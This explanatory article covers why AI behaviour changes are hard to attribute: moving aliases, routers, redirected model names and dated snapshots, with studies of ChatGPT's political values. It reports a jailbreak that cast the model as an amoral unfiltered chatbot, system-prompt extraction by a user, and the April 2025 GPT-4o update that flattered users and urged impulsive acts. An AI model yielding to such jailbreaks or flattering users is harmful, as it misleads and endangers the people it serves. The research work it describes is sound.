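# Model aliases, automatic routers and unannounced model swaps: why it is hard to say which AI model behaved how

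## How a request reaches a model, and what attribution requires

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that a company adjusts during training and then freezes. Each fixed set of weights is called a snapshot, and its maker usually names it by release date or version number. OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control. Everyone else reaches those models through a consumer app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers.

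Either way, the user supplies a name and the company decides which model runs behind it. Some names are meant to be switched from one snapshot to another, and some that look fixed have been switched too. This matters to anyone who studies the values these systems express, for instance by giving one of them the same political statements every month and recording how often it agrees. Such a number is a value score. If the score rises from 42% agreement in May to 52% in June, the model may have changed, or a different model may have answered in June. Attribution means establishing which part of the system caused a behaviour or a change in it.

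### From the screen to the answer

Suppose someone opens ChatGPT and types "Should rich people pay more tax?" Companies publish only parts of what happens next, and the order of steps differs between products, so the route described here is simplified.

The person has already picked a name from a menu or accepted the default. That name is a product label, and it can stay the same when the model changes. For example, OpenAI kept the label GPT-5.5 Instant when it updated the model in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026.

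Software then matches the name to a particular snapshot. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time, so the same alias may lead to different snapshots on different days. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of API updates, has four entries between 5 May and 6 August 2026 for the alias `chat-latest`, which follows the model in ChatGPT. A provider can also redirect a name that users take to be fixed, serving requests for it with a different snapshot, as Google did with a dated Gemini 2.5 Pro name in May 2025.

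A request may also go to one of several models. A router, such as the one OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August 2025, chooses a model for each message. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users a different version to compare results, and a staged rollout extends a new version to a growing share of users over hours or days. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, it warned that availability could vary during the rollout and could depend on administrators' settings in managed workspaces. Two colleagues with the same subscription could therefore have had different models to choose from that day.

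Before a user's question reaches a model, the company adds text to it. In the system prompt, which is placed ahead of the user's message, the company might instruct the model to present several sides of a political dispute. The app may also insert stored notes about the user or web search results. Adding one sentence to the system prompt can change how the model answers questions about taxes without any change to its weights.

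Safety filters check the request and often the answer. A filter can block the exchange or trigger a fallback, which sends the request to a second model. Fallbacks also happen when a user reaches a usage limit or the first model is unavailable.

The snapshot then processes the text on one of many servers. Differences in hardware or software between servers can slightly change the results of its calculations, sometimes enough to change a word in the output. Companies also change how a model is served without changing its name. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI announced that changes to its serving software had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster, with the weights unchanged. On 13 March, it fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, which converts pictures into input for the model, and told developers that some image tasks might improve.

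The last step is sampling. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece of text, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidates, and the settings `top_p` and `top_k` exclude unlikely ones. A person who asks the same question about taxes twice can therefore get two different answers even if nothing in the system has changed.

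All of this makes up the served configuration. A different model can answer under the same name because an alias moved, a provider redirected an identifier, a router or experiment selected another model, or a fallback model took over. The system prompt, filters, serving software and sampling settings can change the answer even when the model stays the same.

An API customer has more control over a request than an app user does. The customer's software specifies a model identifier, supplies its own system prompt and, where the company still permits it, sets the temperature. In a 2023 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"*, a participant wrote that ChatGPT changes over time, while API models are meant to be static and a change in one of them would be a bug.

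That is still a fair description of what dated identifiers are for, though `chat-latest` has since made the app's changing model available through the API. OpenAI defined that alias in June 2026 as the latest "Instant" model used in ChatGPT, but by August had changed the definition to the latest model available there to Plus and Pro subscribers. A researcher who calls it gets a snapshot from the app without the app's system prompt, stored notes or router, so the resulting value score is poor evidence of what ChatGPT users read that week.

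### What the companies promise about names

As of autumn 2026, the rules are in developer documentation: Google's list of Gemini models, Google's *Gemini deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. (Deprecating a model means announcing that it will be retired.) The table's information on Anthropic's aliases comes from the 2025 version of the company's *Models overview*.

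| | Names that move | Names meant to stay put | Minimum notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `chat-latest` | Dated names, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; possibly only 2 weeks for previews | The model is inaccessible |
| Anthropic | Aliases, typically within a week of a new snapshot (2025) | Dated names, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
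| Google | `gemini-flash-latest` and similar | "Stable" names, such as `gemini-3.6-flash` | 2 weeks for previews; no fixed minimum for stable models | The endpoint is off, according to the policy |

Anthropic has made the firmest promise about dated names, stating in its 2025 documentation that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. Its newer identifiers, such as `claude-opus-4-8`, have a version number but no date, so their form no longer shows whether they are snapshots or aliases. OpenAI's `gpt-5.6` has a similar form and is an alias that OpenAI routes to `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI's changelog and retirement notices add to the confusion by applying the word "snapshot" to names ending in "latest".

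Google makes a weaker promise, saying only that its stable models "usually don't change". A "latest" alias switches to each new release in its model line, which can be a stable, preview or experimental model. Google emails customers two weeks before a switch only if it is a breaking change. Google Cloud, however, points its auto-updated aliases only to stable models.

Google's naming rule does not define a "breaking" change. OpenAI lists changes in how models respond to prompts from one snapshot to the next as backwards-compatible, meaning that they do not break a customer's software, and tells developers to expect them. If Google uses the same definition, it could, without advance notice, point a "latest" alias to a model that answers political questions quite differently.

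Google has also departed from its written retirement policy, under which a model that has been shut down is "completely turned off". According to Google's release notes for 9 March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had been shut down and its name, `gemini-3-pro-preview`, now pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Google had announced the shutdown in the notes only eleven days earlier, less than the two weeks it now gives as the minimum notice for previews.

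On 8 October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for stable model names too. Requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` now go to `gemini-3.6-flash`, and requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` go to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been on general release for eight weeks. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an independent copy of Google's announcements, has a similar entry for 6 November about an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search.

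Developers had reason to expect otherwise. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked whether a retired name would fail or redirect. A reply posted some time after the release of Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 said that retired names return an error and that only the "latest" alias moves to newer models. The March redirect had already contradicted this, and the October redirects soon did too.

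For research, an error is better than a redirect because it stops the study on a known day and the researcher notices. After a redirect, answers keep arriving under the old name, and the monthly value score continues without interruption, though it now includes a different model's answers.

### What comes back with an answer

An API response carries some information about its origin. Google's includes a response identifier, the time of the request and a field named `modelVersion`, which Google's *Class GenerateContentResponse* defines as the model version used to generate the response. Researchers can't detect a redirect from the requested name alone. Saving `modelVersion` with every answer may reveal one, provided that Google fills the field with the name of the model that ran and not the name in the request. In the toolkit for app developers from Firebase, Google's app-building platform,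 the field reads "unknown-model-version" when the server sends no value.

OpenAI's responses contain a `model` field. For its older chat interface, OpenAI also introduced a system fingerprint, a short string that represents the backend configuration that produced the answer. A new fingerprint is a sign that something in the backend changed, but it does not identify what. A constant fingerprint does not establish that the backend stayed the same, because outsiders do not know which changes require OpenAI to issue a new one. The `openai-version` web header is also easy to misread, because it gives the version of the interface, not the model. Its value was still `2020-10-01` in a July 2025 copy of OpenAI's reference.

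None of these fields covers the whole served configuration. A version name leaves out the filters, the serving software, the hardware, any text the company added and the share of other users' requests that went to the same place. The company also writes the fields, so an outsider has to trust them or test them.

It is also hard to find out which model an alias pointed to on a past date. Anthropic offers a lookup service that, in its 2025 form, took an identifier or alias and returned the model's identifier and release date. The service gives only an alias's current target, so a history exists only if somebody has saved the result each day.

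*More detailed information about models*, a developer forum thread, contains a complaint that OpenAI's equivalent service does not show where aliases point. In another thread, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when an alias had moved. The reply included a hand-made table of aliases, a recollection that `gpt-4o` had moved about a month after its new snapshot appeared, and a claim that OpenAI had repointed some audio models without announcing it. These are developers' claims, but the hand-made table suggests that an official history is hard to find.

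Asking a model what it is gives only weak evidence of its identity. A model has no access to the label on its own weights, and it generates a name by the same prediction process as the rest of its text. The name may come from training that taught the model to introduce itself in a certain way, from training documents about other models, including older ones, or from a system prompt.

Suppose a company swaps the snapshot behind an app and leaves the system prompt alone. If the old snapshot gave the product's name 95 times in 100 when asked what it was, and the new one does the same, the user can't tell from that name which snapshot is running. A changed answer is only weak evidence of a swap, because somebody may have edited the system prompt. Even an accurate answer of "GPT-5.5 Instant" would not have distinguished the model before 28 May 2026 from the one after it.

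### When a score moves

Behind one name, then, there may be several configurations at once. Number them with *k*. Let *w*ₖ be the share of requests that go to configuration *k*, with all the shares adding up to 1, and let *P*ₖ(*y* | *x*) be the probability that this configuration gives answer *y* to question *x*. What an outsider sees is the mixture:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *P*ₖ(*y* | *x*)

If the shares are the same for every question, a value score mixes in the same way. The observed score is *V* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*v*ₖ, where *v*ₖ is the score of configuration *k* on its own. Suppose snapshots A and B agree with 40% and 60% of a set of political statements. If 90% of requests go to A and the rest to B, the observed score is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42%. If the company later sends 60% of requests to B, the score rises to 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52%, although neither snapshot has changed. The score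 would also rise to 52% if the shares stayed at 90 and 10 but the company replaced A with a snapshot that agreed with about 51% of the statements.

For a change between two dates the arithmetic separates into two parts:

*V*′ − *V* = Σₖ (*w*′ₖ − *w*ₖ) *v*ₖ + Σₖ *w*′ₖ (*v*′ₖ − *v*ₖ)

The prime marks denote the later date. The first sum is the change due to shares, and the second is the change due to the configurations themselves. An outsider who has only *V* and *V*′ cannot compute either sum, because that requires the separate scores, obtained by calling each configuration directly, and the shares, which usually only the company has.

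The shares also depend on the question and on the person asking. A router may send a short question about taxes to one model and a request for a long analysis to another, so rewording a questionnaire can change the mixture. An A/B test usually keeps an account in one group, so a researcher with a single account sees only one configuration and may mistake it for the whole mixture. If scores from several accounts fall into two clusters, assignment by account is a likely explanation. If every account shows the same blend, the company may be choosing a configuration for each message, or using a single configuration whose answers vary.

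### Dating a change, reproducing the old behaviour, assigning a cause

People who claim that a model "changed" tend to conflate three tasks. Each task requires different evidence, and completing one does not complete the others.

To date a change, a researcher needs either a dated record from the provider or a series of measurements made with the same questions and settings. Measurements can only place the change between the last result that looks like the old model and the first that looks like the new one, so a monthly questionnaire dates it to within a month. A staged rollout has no single date. Provider records also have gaps. Google reported in its release notes that `gemini-flash-latest` moved on 21 January and 19 May 2026. Under Google's rule, the alias should have moved again with Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash in July, August and September, but Google did not mention it in the entries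 for those releases.

A forum post from summer 2026, *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, shows how hard attribution is from outside. Its author had been using the model to score batches of 33 one-second audio clips, with settings unchanged since 15 April and the temperature at zero. The scores had recently become less consistent, and the author asked Google whether it had swapped the model between 6 July and 6 August.

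Google's release notes list no such swap. They include a 21 July entry on the deprecation of the temperature setting, but it doesn't specify whether the setting still worked on this model. The author also compared "the same kind of audio" rather than identical clips. A swap, a setting that had stopped working, or harder clips could each explain the complaint. If the author had saved a few clips in April and sent them again every day, they could have ruled out harder clips and narrowed the date of the change to a day.

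Reproducing the old behaviour requires running the old configuration. Saved transcripts show what a system wrote, but not how it would respond to a new question. OpenAI will remove the dated GPT-5 snapshot from its API on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring them. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until then, a retired Claude model may remain available for a while on a partner's platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own retirement schedule.

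A provider can also restrict access to a model before retiring it. On 18 September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, so a research group new to them cannot check another group's earlier results. Providers can also remove settings that a study relied on. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 returns an error if a request sets temperature, `top_p` or `top_k`. A study that set the temperature to zero to make answers more consistent cannot be rerun on that version as written. A replication has to ask each question many times and compare the distributions of answers.

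Attributing a change in behavior to one component requires a comparison in which only that component differs. Through the API, an outsider can compare two snapshots using identical prompts, or compare two system prompts on the same snapshot. Outsiders can't control the filters, the serving software or the share of requests routed to each model, so the evidence about these comes mostly from the company's own account. Outsiders can partly test that account. For example, if a company says that routing alone caused a shift in its app's behavior, the models behind the router should score the same as before when called directly.

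The repair of GPT-5.4's image encoder shows that one of these tasks can be possible when another is not. The date of the repair, 13 March 2026, is public, and so is OpenAI's account of the cause. But users can't reproduce the fault, because OpenAI put the repaired encoder behind the same name and offered no way to call the faulty one. By contrast, when two dated snapshots are both still available, anyone can reproduce the difference in their value scores and attribute it to the change of snapshot, but nobody outside the company knows what in the training produced it.

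## Two studies that compared dated versions of ChatGPT

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March, which OpenAI denied. Outsiders could test this because OpenAI's API offered dated March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to all four snapshots in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* A 2025 study also used dated snapshots, to test whether ChatGPT's political answers had moved to the right.

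### March against June 2023

Chen and colleagues sent each question as an ordinary user message, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit variation in the answers. The revised version of their paper covers eight tasks, twice as many as the first. Each task has its own main measure, such as the share of correct answers in mathematics or the share of poll questions that a model answered at all. For every task, the researchers also recorded response length and "mismatch", or how often two versions of the same model gave different final answers to the same question.

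The mismatch shows changes that don't show up in an average. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only slightly, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version must have corrected some mistakes while making new ones. A value score can likewise stay level while individual answers move in opposite directions.

| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
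|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | nearly all | nearly all |
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code that passed tests as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code that passed after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

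The sensitive questions were 100 queries that a chatbot is not supposed to answer directly, and the researchers labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in its March version and 5 in its June version, while the number GPT-3.5 answered rose from 2 to 8. GPT-4's responses also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. Its March version tended to explain a refusal in a paragraph, while the June version gave a one-line apology.

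Chen and colleagues then wrapped each question in a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. This one told a story in which the model had to play an amoral chatbot with no filter. It worked on March GPT-4 for 78 of the 100 questions and on June GPT-4 for 31, but it still worked almost every time on GPT-3.5. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably put a stronger "safety layer" into the June GPT-4. They couldn't tell whether that layer was in the weights or in separate software around them, since a refusal looks the same to the customer either way.

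The opinion survey used OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American public opinion polls, with the added instruction "Pick the best single option". GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in its March version and 22.1% in its June version. For example, when asked about America's future importance in the world, the March version predicted a decline, while the June version replied that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

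GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both versions, but 27% of its opinions changed. Some of that could have been chance, so Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% came from the change of snapshot.

GPT-4's change is harder to account for in a value score. Anyone who scored only the answered questions would have about 1,470 answers from March and about 330 from June. Suppose both versions would choose the more liberal option on the same 60% of questions if they answered them all. If the June version declined those questions more often than the others, its score might fall to 50% even though it had not switched sides on any question. Chen and colleagues reported how often GPT-4 answered and how often its answers changed, but they did not place the answers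 on a left–right scale. Their study is good evidence that GPT-4 became more reluctant to express opinions, but it does not show whether the model's answers moved left or right.

### The prime-number result

Arithmetic got most of the publicity. The first version of the paper tested whether the models could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime (divisible only by 1 and itself). Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June.

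All 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed this and argued that the test could not separate a loss of ability from a change of habit. The arithmetic is simple. Imagine a program that pays no attention to the number and says "prime" with probability *q*. On a set of primes it scores *q*. On composite numbers, which have other divisors, it scores 1 − *q*. On an equal mix its expected score is

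½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = 50%,

whatever *q* is. If *q* dropped from 0.976 to 0.024, this program would reproduce the headline result exactly, though it was never able to recognise a prime in the first place.

The original test had no composite numbers, so Narayanan and Kapoor ran it on 500 of them. Each was the product of two primes and lay in the same range as the original numbers. They excluded any with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task.

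They distinguished capability, what a model can do under some prompt, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular one. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training on huge amounts of text, which is so expensive that companies don't repeat it for an existing model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, shapes how the model responds, and companies do it regularly. One would therefore expect behaviour to change a lot between March and June and capability to change little. They thought everything in the paper fitted that expectation. They also reported that Zaharia had confirmed he and his co-authors weren't accusing OpenAI of deliberately degrading the model.

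Chen and colleagues revised their paper, citing the criticism and adding 500 composite numbers drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The June version called about 99% of all the numbers composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. But the March version's 84% is far above guessing, which seems to contradict the claim that all four snapshots were equally bad.

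The choice of composites probably explains most of the disagreement. About two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are multiples of 2 or 5. Chen and colleagues drew at random and so included such numbers, which Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded. If March GPT-4 still got 97.6% of the primes right, an overall score of 84.0% means it got 2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4% of the composites right. A model that recognized multiples of 2 and 5 and called nearly every other number prime would do about as well.

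The two groups also disagreed about the quality of GPT-4's written reasoning. Chen and colleagues checked how the March version worked through eight numbers. They found the logic mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven cases, but noted errors such as the claim that 4,323 ÷ 3 leaves a remainder. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at similar transcripts and objected that the model listed all the divisors to try, then gave its conclusion without trying them.

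Neither side disputes that the June version stopped showing any working, even though the prompt told it to think step by step. March GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average and June GPT-4 fewer than four, about enough for "No". In March the instruction raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, and in June it made almost no difference (51.0% and 51.1%). Narayanan and Kapoor also found the working missing in their own tests. This is a real change between two snapshots, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 had lost the ability to reason about primes, because a different prompt might have brought the working back.

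The coding task shows the same confusion more clearly. The researchers gave each model 50 easy programming problems and submitted its output unedited to a website that tests solutions. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the website could not run code that included them. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. For the revision, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and tested again. The June version then solved 70% of the same problems, 18 percentage points above the earlier version's 52%.

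Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later gave a talk that raised the general question of whether a test measures something intrinsic to the model or an artefact of the prompt. The question also applies to the opinion survey. The June snapshot of GPT-4 declined 78% of the poll questions under one wording, and a more insistent wording might have got more answers. The fall in its response rate should therefore be attributed to the snapshot and the prompt together.

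OpenAI could have ended much of the argument by publishing what it had changed in June. Willison (2023), a programmer who doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

### "Turning right?"

Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu, of Peking University and Renmin University in China, gave versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Political Compass Test. Their article, "Turning right? An experimental study on the political value shift in large language models", appeared in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* in early 2025. The test is an online questionnaire of 62 items that places a respondent on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

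Hedrih (2025) reports in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* that the researchers worked in developer mode and kept earlier answers from influencing later ones. They left the randomness setting at its default, so that answers would vary as much as they do for ordinary users, and submitted the prompts from three accounts in case answers differed by user. All the versions scored in the libertarian-left quadrant, but the newer ones were closer to the right. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* adds that the shift was statistically significant on both axes and larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.

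Press accounts differ on the number of repetitions. Desmarais (2025), in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*, wrote that the researchers repeated the questions more than 3,000 times with each model. Hedrih reported 3,000 responses per model, while ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* gave 3,000 as the total. Three thousand responses would contain 186,000 answers if each "response" is a complete test, or amount to about 48 tests if each is an answer to one item.

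None of these accounts includes how far the scores moved on either axis. Statistical significance doesn't show that the change was large, because with enough repetitions even a tiny difference becomes significant. Asking the same 62 items thousands of times also gives a precise estimate only of how a model answers those items. The accounts also omit how refusals were treated, which is a serious gap given the collapse in GPT-4's response rate on OpinionQA. Two researchers could get different compass scores from identical transcripts if one dropped the refusals and the other counted them as neutral.

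Only ZME Science named any snapshots. It contrasted GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 with GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 and GPT-4-1106. The digits stand for 13 June and 6 November 2023, so the "shift over time" between these versions took less than five months and ended more than a year before the article came out. Gizmodo said it was tempting to link the result to the technology industry's embrace of Donald Trump, but reported that the researchers preferred technical explanations. If ZME Science's list includes the newest version in the study, the dates rule out that link, because OpenAI released these snapshots a year before the 2024 presidential election.

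Liu and colleagues proposed several technical causes for the shift. OpenAI might have used different training data for the later versions or adjusted its moderation filters for political topics. The shift might also be an unplanned result of how parts of the training interact. They also suggested that the models learn from their users, noting that GPT-3.5, which was used more, had shifted further.

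A snapshot's weights are frozen, so conversations with users did not shift GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 to the right. They could have had an influence only if OpenAI used them to train the next snapshot. The larger shift in the more heavily used model is also very weak evidence that use caused it, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in many other ways.

In a statement quoted by Hedrih, the researchers said that they had controlled for user interaction and language and that the shifts "were not directly linked to changes in training datasets". This is a stronger claim than their design supports. Using fresh sessions and three accounts rules out contamination from earlier questions and, to some extent, differences between accounts. It can't rule out a change in the training data, because OpenAI doesn't disclose what data it used for each version. The researchers conceded that they could not isolate every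 outside influence. Their method supports only the narrower claim that the later snapshots answered this questionnaire differently from the earlier ones.

### Other studies of values across versions

Later studies using other methods mostly found similar results. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 across 4,000 answers, using dated identifiers to fix the version of each model. The newer models leaned less to the left, though they still produced progressive personality profiles.

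*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) is based on ordinary political conversations instead of a questionnaire. A panel of three models classified each response as liberal, conservative or neither, and the "net liberal lean" is the liberal percentage minus the conservative one. This lean was 8.6 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for GPT-4. The panel members agreed only modestly with each other (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the finding that GPT-3.5 leaned more liberal is more reliable than the size of the gap.

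These studies compare models that OpenAI released months or years apart, so they can miss changes in the versions between. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports how consistently successive models treat paired political prompts, in tone and in helpfulness. The average fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 52.1% for GPT-5.1 and 43.0% for GPT-5.2, but was back up to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. A study of only two of these models could therefore find a mild decline (GPT-5 to GPT-5.5), a sharp decline (GPT-5 to GPT-5.2) or a marked improvement (GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5).

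Repeated measurement avoids this problem. *Changing Tunes*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts often coincided with new releases, as one would expect if new snapshots caused them, but a company may also change its system prompt or filters on the same day.

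Comparing two snapshots also does not show when customers began to get the new behaviour. The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found that GPT-4o's answers jumped on 2 October 2024 and stayed at the new level. It matched the jump to OpenAI's move from the 13 May snapshot to the 6 August one, on 2 or 3 October. No other model in the comparison jumped at the same time. Someone who had only the two snapshots would have placed the change between May and August, but customers who used the model name without a date got it eight weeks after 6 August.

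The same study found a jump on 3 September across several Claude and GPT models, but found no explanation for it. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have swapped that many models on one day, so a change in the study's own questions or software is another possible cause.

The model in the ChatGPT app may not match any dated snapshot. *Value Portrait* (2025) scored three dated versions of GPT-4o on a set of basic human values and found only small, gradual declines from one version to the next. It also scored ChatGPT-4o, which got 0.06 on universalism (roughly, concern for all people and for nature), compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the dated versions. On benevolence (concern for the people close to oneself), ChatGPT-4o got 0.40, compared with 0.53 to 0.79. *Value Portrait* suggests tuning for chat as the likely reason but does not test it. A researcher who used any of the dated versions to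 represent ChatGPT would have overstated ChatGPT's scores on both values.

### Which training step, and for which users

Even a perfect comparison of two snapshots can't separate the effects of the different changes the company made between them. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks a model's stances during post-training, the stage after pre-training, and records how far and how early each stance moves under three methods of training on preferred answers (PPO, DPO and SimPO). The results depended a good deal on the method. In one setting, the measure of opposition on climate-change questions rose by 0.42 under PPO and by 0.11 under DPO, and fell by 0.03 under SimPO. This kind of analysis requires access to the model at intermediate points in training, which outsiders don't have for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

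OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes the company's own test of political bias, which uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics and scores the answers on five kinds of bias. OpenAI could run this test before and after each stage of training to find out where a shift began.

An average score can also miss a change that matters to particular users. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used scripted conversations to compare Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, two releases from Elon Musk's company xAI. In each conversation, a simulated user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. He randomized the user's identity and kept everything else the same. On abortion, the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users but still accommodated conservative ones, even though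 the average position stayed flat.

Only the users' stated politics varied in Timoneda's scripts, so he can attribute the difference between users to that. He can't identify the cause of the difference between the two Groks as precisely. As he points out, outsiders usually can't tell whether training, the system prompt or a filter produced what they see. xAI also released Grok 4, 4.1 Fast and 4.2 between the two versions, and the change could have come with any of them.

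Nobody can repeat the Grok comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available. The dated identifiers that Aksoy and colleagues recommend don't keep a model available. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses, so anyone can still rescore the March and June answers, for instance on a left–right scale. But nobody can tell from them how June GPT-4 would have responded to a different wording.

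## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and testing on users

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew it within a week because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company also published dates, a description of the training and a suspected cause, whereas Chen and colleagues had to guess what it had changed between March and June 2023.

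### What "GPT-4o" meant that week

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test. It began the general rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin (2025) reported. By Saturday he had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for "flatters too much", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

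OpenAI spent the weekend watching usage and feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Altman announced on Tuesday that it had reached all free users overnight and that paying users would follow later in the day.

| April 2025 | Snapshot behind "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT | System prompt |
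|---|---|---|
| Before the 24th | Earlier version; a candidate for accounts in the A/B test | Original |
| 24th–25th | Earlier version for some accounts, new version for others | Original |
| 25th to late on the 27th | New version | Original |
| Late on the 27th to the 28th | New version | Revised |
| 28th–29th | New version for some accounts, earlier version for others | Revised for the new version, unclear for the earlier one |

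So at least three combinations of snapshot and system prompt were called GPT-4o that week. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it kept the revised prompt when it restored the earlier snapshot. If it did, there was a fourth. The dated GPT-4o snapshots in the API were different models from any of these.

Most of the public evidence consisted of transcripts. Willison (2025) highlighted one from Reddit in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and, by the poster's account, advised investing $30,000 in it. The poster also published the prompt. A transcript like this is good evidence that ChatGPT wrote the text, but it doesn't include the system prompt or the name of the snapshot.

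The date of a conversation helps identify which version of the model the user got. According to OpenAI's timeline, a conversation from Saturday, or from Sunday before the late-night prompt change, used the new snapshot with the original prompt. On Thursday or Monday, either snapshot could have produced the response. For a conversation from Tuesday, it would help to know whether the user was on a paid plan.

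Flattery in a transcript is limited evidence that the new version wrote it, because the probability also depends on how many accounts had that version at the time. Suppose the old version responded to a silly business plan with extravagant praise in 10% of attempts and the new version in 60%. Halfway through the rollout, when each version served half the accounts, the probability that a transcript full of praise came from the new version would be 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If the same transcript dated from the week before, when only 2% of accounts had the new version, the probability would be 0.02 × 0.6 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1), or 11%. Most of the extravagant praise that week would have come from the old version because far more people were using it.

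Claims that the update harmed people need the same care. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Altman had been receiving emails about strangely intense conversations since March, before the update, and the version OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too. Only people who were in the A/B test or used ChatGPT between 24 and 29 April could have used the new snapshot.

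### The wrong suspect

On Monday Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison (2025) asked whether anyone had copies of the system message from before and after the change. The user elder_plinius had extracted both from ChatGPT with prompts designed to make it reveal its instructions.

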